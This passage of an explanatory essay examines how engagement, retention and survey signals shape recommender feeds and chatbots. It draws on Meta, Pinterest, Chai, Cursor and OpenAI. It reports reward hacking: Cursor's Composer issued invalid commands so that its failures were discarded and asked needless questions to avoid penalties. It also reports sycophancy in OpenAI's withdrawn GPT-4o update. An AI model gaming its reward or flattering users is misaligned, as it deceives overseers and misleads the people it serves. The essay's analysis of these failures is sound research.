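| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
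| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions increased breadth and seven increased depth, but only six increased both, and some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Image generation, not just training on rewards, contributed to the gains. The ability to generate images on request added 1.7% to breadth in V9, and V10 began to offer images unprompted.

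The models did improve in ways users plainly want. For example, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. But the live tests measured only how much people chatted, and in the two-selves model people can get less out of a product even when they use it more.

The reward model scored V12's answers to real users far above its predecessor's, but people who used V12 chatted less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 toward answers the reward model could not score reliably. They decided to keep later win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

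The table only weakly supports that limit. V14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth of any version. A second reward model, which compares two answers side by side, put V14 at 64.0% and V12 at 66.8%, so only 2.8 points separated the successful version from the failed one. V12's two win rates were 27 points apart, while no other version had a gap of more than 11 points, so a large gap is the better warning sign.

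### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behavior, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or give a heart. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-ups largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. The team still judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

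Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, even if the question is what made the answer good. Because the feedback comes only after the answer, a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups learns to give long answers without asking anything first.

Ending bias caused Meta AI's goodbyes. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the withdrawal.

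The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions just by recognizing the kind of conversation. It can also predict them from how the user reacted earlier in the conversation, because users who liked the earlier answers tend to approve of the next one whatever its quality.

With either shortcut, a reward model can score well on accuracy without assessing the answer's quality. Such a model is little use in training, where it has to choose between several answers to the same request in the same conversation. Some of the 85% accuracy of Meta AI's heart predictor may have come from such shortcuts, because it was measured by comparing responses from different conversations, and hearts cluster in a few kinds of chat.

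Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from separate yes-or-no labels instead of direct comparisons. From a public set of annotators' comparisons, they kept one answer from each pair and labeled it good or bad. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But the annotators had compared two answers to the same request, so the labels had none of the four biases. The experiment shows that yes-or-no labels can work when the judgments behind them are sound.

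Some unwanted habits would remain even with a better reward. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from responses before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Annotators first, users second

To address this, the team based the main reward on the choices of trained annotators, as in ordinary RLHF, and had them pick the more engaging of two responses. The system uses user signals only in rejection sampling, where it ranks answers mainly by the annotator-based reward, with the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation as additional scores.

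The paper cites V12's failure as one reason for this arrangement but never states that V12 was trained directly on user signals. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against optimizing too hard for any reward model's score than against training on users' reactions in particular.

Picking the best of *k* answers once can make any particular answer at most *k* times as common, which limits the harm a bad signal can do. But the program that trained Meta AI on users' heart reactions repeated this selection over roughly 10,000 steps.

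*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same reward, which were picking the highest-scoring of several answers and training with reinforcement learning. The researchers work on Ash, a mental health chatbot, and their reward combined predictions of 26 user behaviors, including appreciation, insight and complaints. With simulated users, picking the best of 64 answers increased agreement and insight and reduced complaints. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chatbot's answers from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users then showed less agreement and insight, and more of them disengaged.

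The same study shows how a harmful reward can look beneficial. When Zhu and colleagues picked answers only by how likely the user was to agree, predicted retention rose by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from the full set of 26 signals. Signs of distress also fell, which would normally suggest that a mental health chatbot was helping. But users' messages became 2.4 words shorter on average, and the researchers concluded that people were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

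The Chinese company MiniMax, which runs a role-play app, has also turned to annotators. MiniMax reports in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that training on raw likes, session length or number of turns led models toward controversial or "clickbait" content, or made them bland and repetitive. It now has a large team of annotators use the app in place of ordinary users. It discards feedback on low-quality responses and stops training when the chatbot's output becomes less varied. MiniMax gives no figures for the earlier failures, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

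Annotators are not a perfect standard either. Meta's annotators choose the more engaging response, so a reward based on their choices can favor the same things as engagement ranking. Their choices are also hard to predict. Reward models trained on earlier batches correctly predicted only 50% to 55% of later choices from live chats, where guessing would give 50%.

### What users know that annotators don't

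Han and colleagues make a reasonable case for keeping users involved. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and know whether an answer met them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently missed this and preferred the uncorrected answers.

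Such errors might explain some disappointing results with user feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on feedback found in conversations improved scores on the MTBench benchmark but not on a harder one. Still, a written correction includes information about what was wrong, which a heart or thumbs-up lacks.

What users do with an answer can be more informative than a quick reaction to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

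Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Neither thumbs-ups nor Cursor's reward measured whether a question was needed, so thumbs-ups discourage clarifying questions and Cursor's reward encouraged too many.

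Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. This is convincing for code that doesn't run or a chatbot that answers a greeting with a goodbye, but less so for flattery, which pleases the person it misleads. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations received thumbs-ups more often than average.

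Clicks can also work as a reward when the text is short and the user can check it quickly. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that writes search suggestions for the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, with clicks as part of its reward. In a 30-day live test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding clicks. But a search suggestion leaves little room for manipulation, and a shopper who clicks on a misleading one can see right away that the results are wrong.

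## Does rewarding long-term retention prevent exploitation?

Users may take weeks to become disappointed with flattery or a feed full of clickbait, and by then they have already clicked or liked it. The argument for rewarding retention instead is that people eventually give up products they find worthless, so a system rewarded for bringing them back next month gains little by exploiting them today.

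### Why exploited users might leave

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A single user's decision is a crude signal of welfare, because the user in the earlier example kept visiting until welfare reached zero.

A large group of users gives a better signal, because people differ in what else they could be doing and those with better alternatives leave first. Suppose the value of the alternative, $W$, is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across the group, and the other numbers stay as they were:

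| Moreishness *p* | Items per visit | Share of the group who visit | Items per member of the group | Welfare per member of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 36% | 5 | 2.7 |

Total use does not change, because the longer visits exactly make up for the missing visitors. A company that tracked only total use would not notice that nearly two thirds of its users had left. The share who visit falls in step with welfare, so a company that rewarded visits would have a reason to keep moreishness low. The match is exact only because of the even spread, but raising moreishness without adding value will drive people away under any spread that includes some users who are close to leaving.

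The argument assumes that people decide calmly whether to visit and know how the visit will go. Someone who opens an app out of habit, or because they feel lonely and it is always there, does not fit the model.

### How Pinterest predicts who will come back

Even if return visits are a good signal, they are hard for a ranking system to learn from. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a paper about Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. Returns are rare compared with clicks, they come late, and they are hard to credit to anything in particular. A user may look at several hundred Pins this week and come back next Tuesday, and the log does not show which Pin, if any, was the reason.

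Platforms that rank by a weighted sum of predicted actions have a similar problem. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, they have no agreed way to find out which weights bring the most people back. Each experiment has to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data covers more combinations, but users who reply a lot may differ in many other ways from users who don't.

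Wang and colleagues start from the goal they would ideally maximize:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_t\right]$$

$R_t$ is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period after recommendation $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Pinterest then replaces $R_t$ with something it can observe the same day. When a user opens a Pin, the app shows related Pins, which lead to more related Pins. The first of Pinterest's substitute rewards adds up what the user does along that trail:

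$$\hat R_t = P(\text{user opens the Pin}) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i \;\middle|\; \text{user opens the Pin}\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the action at step $i$, such as a save, a download or a screenshot. Suppose each of these is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a user saves the second Pin on the trail and downloads the fifth, the original recommendation earns $0.9 + 0.9^4$, or about 1.56, even if the user only opened the original Pin.

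To choose which actions to reward, the team looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to predict, from a single day's behavior, who would become a regular user. The model ranked a future regular above another user 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

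Days when a user clicked more than usual were a good sign that they would return, but days with more clicks per Pin shown were a bad sign. The same was true of brief contact with many different topics. Saves and long trails of related Pins were good signs by either measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that how people engage predicts their return better than how much they see.

Pinterest tested three rewards on its home feed, each for three to four weeks with 1.5% of traffic. A session counts as "successful" if the user takes at least one action such as saving, searching or opening a Pin.

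| What the reward counts | Successful sessions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Pins opened and abandoned almost at once (a penalty) | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with a Pin unlike the user's established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first reward also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%, and a version for notifications raised it by about 0.11%. These results are the most direct evidence that the substitutes affect whether users return. The increases are small, but on a platform of Pinterest's size, a tenth of a percent is a lot of people.

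Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins initially counted any Pin closed within one second. Home feed results improved overall, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. Half a second turned out to be a better cutoff for them. So a reward chosen because it predicted retention had reduced retention for this group.

Wang and colleagues justify these rewards by arguing that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns. After a session of more than five minutes, the typical user came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after a shorter one. But this is only a correlation, and people who like Pinterest probably both stay longer and return sooner. The argument also relies on session length, the measure that misleads in the two-selves model. The team did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent more time on the site.

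### What the longer tests found

The strongest evidence for a long horizon comes from tests in which the results reversed over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a test in which Facebook removed, for one group of users, some of the penalties on low-quality posts, including clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

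A company that had judged either change after three weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Pinterest ran its tests for about that long, so it might also have missed a later reversal.

The workshop participants behind the paper agreed on two broader claims. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people than showing posts in order of time, and adding measures of quality often keeps more still. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years and that fewer of those users stayed. The public figures mostly measure something else:

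| Platform | Change under a mostly chronological feed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time spent, and still falling | 10 days |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time spent | 3 months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time spent | 3 months |
| Twitter | 38% fewer posts viewed per day | group created in 2016 |

The tests measured time spent and posts viewed, not return visits. The comparison feeds also included quality measures and other adjustments, so the tests do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The claim about retention relies mainly on statements from people who had seen the companies' internal results. The Facebook and YouTube results also concern activity and watch time rather than retention. One exception is YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012, after which the company reported a long-term rise in retention but gave no figures. The paper identifies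 no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers affects retention.

Company leaders already care about retention more than these public figures suggest. Cunningham writes that they would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small increase in retention. If valuing retention were enough to prevent exploitation, large platforms should have fewer problems than they do.

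Cunningham also explains that spam and misleading headlines reduce retention because they disappoint the people who click on them, whereas hate speech, nudity and partisan attacks typically attract users and bring them back. A person who enjoys partisan attacks may have no complaint about the feed, and the people harmed by those attacks may never have opened the app. Rewarding retention can therefore discourage a platform from cheating its users, but it does much less to discourage content that users enjoy and that harms other people.

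### Chatbot answers picked to keep people talking

Chai, a company whose app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, ran an early test with a generative model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, far weaker than today's chatbots.

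For each reply, Chai's chatbot wrote four candidates, and a small reward model picked one. Chai did not train the chatbot itself on either measure. The researchers trained three versions of the reward model on the app's logs. For the first, they labeled a reply as good if the user went on to send more messages. For the second, they labeled it as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. The third used both criteria. They compared the three versions with the plain chatbot over 30 days, using separate groups of new users, and measured retention as the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

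| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the plain chatbot, so if 10% of its users were still active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13%.

The 70% figure comes from separate tests of conversation length, which normally tracked users for about twelve hours. The version that raised retention by 30.3% made conversations only 16.8% longer. The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, and the one that barely lengthened conversations had twice that gain. These results are evidence against the claim in Irvine and colleagues' summary that longer conversations translate into higher retention. Chai varied how it picked replies, so the test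 can show that better picking brought people back, but not that longer conversations did.

This result is encouraging for retention as a signal. Users who press the button for another reply usually do so because the first one was bad, and people seem to return to a chatbot that gives them fewer bad replies. With a model this weak, many of the gains may have come from avoiding nonsense. Modern chatbots rarely write nonsense, so a company trying to raise retention now has to improve something else, and warmth or flattery may be the easiest option. The researchers did not measure whether users were better off, and picking the best of four replies tests a signal less severely than training a model on it.

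### How a sycophantic update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a company considers whether users return in deciding which model to release. OpenAI published its own account a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a second account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

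OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes involving memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

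The new model did well in offline tests. OpenAI then tested it live with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

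OpenAI began releasing a new version of its chatbot on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and it reached everyone the next day. In the following days the chatbot praised bad ideas, validated doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The Times account adds that the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI by that April. The company's own post does not mention return rates. Engineers had made many candidate updates, and the company tested a handful of the best with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH gave too much praise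 and did too much to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a discussion channel about the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

Neither account suggests that OpenAI trained the model on return visits. The reward based on thumbs ratings helped make the model sycophantic, and the return rate then failed to reveal this and even counted in HH's favor. If users tended to drift away from a flatterer, the return rate should have counted against HH.

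The comparison may also have been too easy. OpenAI went back from HH to GG, a version from late March. Shortly after HH's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. If OpenAI tested HH against GG, users were choosing between two sycophantic models, and the test could not have shown how either compared with an honest one.

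Still, this test measured whether people came back over days. Neither account reports how long it ran or whether people kept coming back to HH after its release, and OpenAI withdrew the model too soon for anyone to find out. Many vocal users hated it at once. They might have stopped using it within months, as supporters of rewarding retention would expect, but a company that chooses between candidates every few weeks would not have waited that long.

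Choosing a model this way applies far less pressure than training on return visits would, because OpenAI had only a handful of finished candidates to choose from. The pressure increases if each new model starts from the version that brought the most people back last time. The company is then doing a slow form of rejection sampling on whole models instead of single answers.

### Wanting to come back without enjoying it

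Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Retention depends on wanting, so a chatbot that isn't helping its users can still keep them if it can make them want to come back.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding different amounts of a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version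 and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
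| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

Over the month, people found the warm versions less appealing but grew more attached to them. They also felt less understood, so the attachment did not come from a deepening relationship. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but small average effects.

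Kirk and colleagues also classified how each person's response to the chatbot changed over the month. About 23% came to want it more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed emotional topics.

These results support only part of the worry about retention. The researchers asked everyone to talk to the chatbot each weekday, so they could not measure whether people would have returned by choice. They measured wanting mostly by what people said about their sadness and their plans. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of it may be the ordinary sadness people feel when something ends.

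The one behavioral measure gave a weaker result. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version, but warm versions as a group did not differ clearly from cold ones. After a month, participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a second study who had talked to a chatbot only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

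The study found that wanting can grow without any gain in well-being, though warmth did not make people measurably unhappier either. In the two-selves model, that is already a loss, and a retention reward would give a company no reason to avoid it. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that level. If attachment does bring people back, training for retention would push models the rest of the way.

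In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. After adjusting for people's scores on each measure at the start, they found that those who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more prone to compulsive use. Daily use was most strongly linked to emotional dependence.

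This does not establish that heavy use caused harm. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. Someone whose month was going badly may have both used the chatbot more and grown lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

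In the randomized comparisons, people spent the most time with the expressive voice, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, they ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations were associated with less dependence than freely chosen ones, whereas in the British trial emotional topics led people to rely on the chatbot more. So a version that people use more does not always make them more dependent.

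But the expressive voice itself led people to spend more time, so the comparison, which holds time constant, would miss any harm from the extra minutes. An experiment that randomly limited some people's daily use would give a clearer answer.

Retention can be very high while someone is coming to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users came back every day for hours, and a retention measure would have counted those visits as successes. These cases cannot show how often chatbots cause a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

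### Does coming back show that a product is useful?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It contrasts this with time spent, pointing out that less time in the product often means that it worked. A chatbot that books a doctor's appointment in one minute has served its user better than one that takes twenty, and the user has a good reason to try it again.

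This argument is strong for practical tasks. People who use a chatbot to fix code or understand a lab result usually find out whether it helped, and they can easily switch to a competitor. Chai's users seem to have judged the quality of replies similarly. Retention also has an advantage over hearts and thumbs-ups because users decide whether to return after they have had time to see how useful the answer was.

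Rewarding long-term retention prevents exploitation less well when the product itself creates the reason to return, because the metric counts all returning users the same way. Someone may come back to a companion chatbot because they feel heard, or because they have stopped calling their friends. A person who believes a chatbot's false claim that they have made a great discovery has a strong reason to return and develop it.

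An average return rate can also hide harm to a few users. After releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Times calculates would be 560,000 people. These signs may be unrelated to ChatGPT. But if all of these people left, the number of users would fall by only 0.07%, less than the change Pinterest saw from a single new reward. If they instead became dependent and came back more often, the average return rate would rise slightly.

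OpenAI has continued to treat the number of returning users as a goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. More daily users can mean that more people find the product useful, but a target set in response to complaints that the chatbot had become too cold also gives staff a reason to make it warmer.

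OpenAI's statements from 2026 focus on time spent. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, promises that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but it does not mention return visits. In March, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment would forbid training a chatbot to prolong conversations for their own sake. It does less to rule out choosing the version that brings the most people back, because OpenAI's August 2025 statement treats a return visit as evidence of benefit.

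## Does asking users what they value prevent exploitation?

A company can't tell from a return visit why someone came back, but it can ask. An item-level survey lets people say that a video wasted their time even though they watched it to the end. Ranking feeds by such answers has modestly reduced the content that people complain about. Surveys seem less promising for chatbots, because a chatbot writes the text that users rate and can learn to write whatever earns a good rating.

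### How a few answers become a ranking score

Very few users answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. These are too few to rank videos directly, so a platform uses them to train a model that predicts how each user would answer about each candidate video, and adds the prediction to the ranking score.

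Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula:

$$\text{score}(\text{user}, \text{video}) = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{user}, \text{video}) + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms include predicted likes and follows. TikTok asks users in one survey whether they liked the video, and in another whether it is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. Each complaint gets its own prediction and weight, much as each action does in X's formula.

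Meta has tried a more cautious version on a video feed. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a favorable answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

| Predicted probability *p* | Change in the video's score |
|---|---|
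| Above 0.76 | + α |
| Between 0.38 and 0.76 | none |
| Below 0.38 | − β × (0.38 − *p*) |

Meta tunes α and β, both positive. A video with $p$ of 0.30 loses 0.08β, and one with $p$ of 0.10 loses 0.28β. The model has to be right 80% of the time before it promotes a video, but only about 60% of the time before it demotes one. Excluding neutral answers, users would have welcomed roughly two in five of the videos it demotes.

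### Where bias gets in

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose 1,000 users see a survey about the same video. Half of them like surveys, and in this group 80% enjoyed the video and 10% answer. In the other half, 40% enjoyed it and 2% answer. The platform receives 60 answers, 44 of them favorable, and concludes that 73% of viewers enjoyed the video, when only 60% did.

TikTok corrects for this by training a second model to predict how likely each user is to answer, then weighting each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, each answer from the first group counts 10 times and each answer from the second counts 50 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. Yu and colleagues found that the correction helped most for the quarter of users least likely to respond. For them, the chance that the model scored a disliked video as more likely to be disliked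 than another video rose from 71% to 85.5%.

The correction assumes that two users with similar inputs to the model are equally likely to answer the survey, whatever they thought of the video. If only annoyed users answer, the estimate will still be wrong. The estimate also leaves out people who have already quit the app. Some users tap an answer at random, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave for future work.

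The timing of a survey also affects which videos it covers. Kuaishou surveys users only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it gets no responses about videos that people swipe away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random, including after skipped videos.

A survey's wording also affects whether it measures what users value. In January 2026, Meta described a survey on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, that asks to what extent a video matches the user's interests. A poker video may closely match the interests of someone who is trying to give up gambling. Self-image can also affect the answer to almost any question, since people may prefer to think of themselves as people who value documentaries.

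The prediction model can also make the survey score depend on engagement. Both Meta systems feed it the main ranking system's predictions of what the user will do, such as liking or skipping the video. If those predictions were its only inputs, the survey could only change how much each kind of engagement counts. Two videos with the same predicted engagement would always get the same survey score, even if users would call one of them a waste of time.

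Meta's models also use other inputs, including information about the content, so the problem is only partial. But Bakhshi and colleagues found that users' answers had little statistical overlap with any engagement signal. Some of the difference is probably noise, and some is the information that makes a survey worth running. A model that relies heavily on engagement will predict neither well.

Kuaishou trains a separate part of its ranking network on survey answers, because the much more plentiful behavioral data would otherwise outweigh them. That part still builds on features the network learned from behavior. Li and colleagues defend their survey by showing that users engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying. This shows that people aren't answering at random, but it is an odd argument for a signal meant to correct engagement, because the survey adds less the more closely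 it agrees with engagement.

### What surveys changed in live feeds

Three companies have published results for four such systems, two of them Meta's. The changes below are relative to the feed without the survey model, except TikTok's retention figure, which comes from an upgrade to the model.

| Feed | Test | Survey answers | Complaints and violations | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | over 10 million users | high ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | rule violations −0.3% | improved, no figure given |
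| Meta's return question | 14 days | not reported | reported content −1.4%, "not interested" −2.6% | sessions per user +0.03% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the app | 7 days | "satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5% | not reported | about +0.04% |
| TikTok | length not given | "inappropriate" −2.1% | reports −1.8%, dislikes −2.6% | +0.01% |

Bakhshi and colleagues label their figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but a change in sessions per user only makes sense as a percentage.

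Complaints fell wherever the companies reported them, as expected if surveys identify content that holds people's attention without pleasing them. The better survey answers are weaker evidence, because each company judged its model by the same question it had trained it on. Engagement on Reels also rose by 5.2%, which in the two-selves model could mean either better or more moreish content. The drop in low ratings makes better content the more likely explanation.

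The retention gains are tiny, and two weeks is a short test, given that the results of Facebook's experiment with low-quality posts took far longer to reverse. Still, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports a similar expert view, that surveys can help retention. Surveys remain a minor part of most feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that many platforms use them to gauge general sentiment but not to rank content, because the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people.

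### The question that best predicts a return

Bakhshi and colleagues also compared three wordings. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 200,000 answers in 18 countries, asking each question separately. They then tested whether adding a user's answer to their other data helped a model predict whether that user would return to watch videos the next day.

| Question added to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
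|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |

As might be expected, asking people whether they will return helps predict whether they do. This makes the question useful to a company that wants retention, but it also shares retention's weaknesses. For example, someone who opens the app every night and regrets it can truthfully answer "very likely".

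The worth-your-time question added nothing to the prediction, which Bakhshi and colleagues treat as a weakness. But if people sometimes return to things that aren't worth their time, a good measure of worth should sometimes disagree with retention. The differences between topics fit this reading. For videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, the correlation between people's intention to return and whether the videos were worth their time was 0.69. For celebrities, technology and fashion, it was only 0.51, and a match with the user's interests predicted intention to return better. The researchers did not rank a feed by the worth-your-time answers, so the study does not show which question would have served users better.

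### People ask for more of their own side

A feed that gives people what they ask for can still be bad for political debate. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

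The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

The researchers then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed made no significant difference to how people felt about either side after reading.

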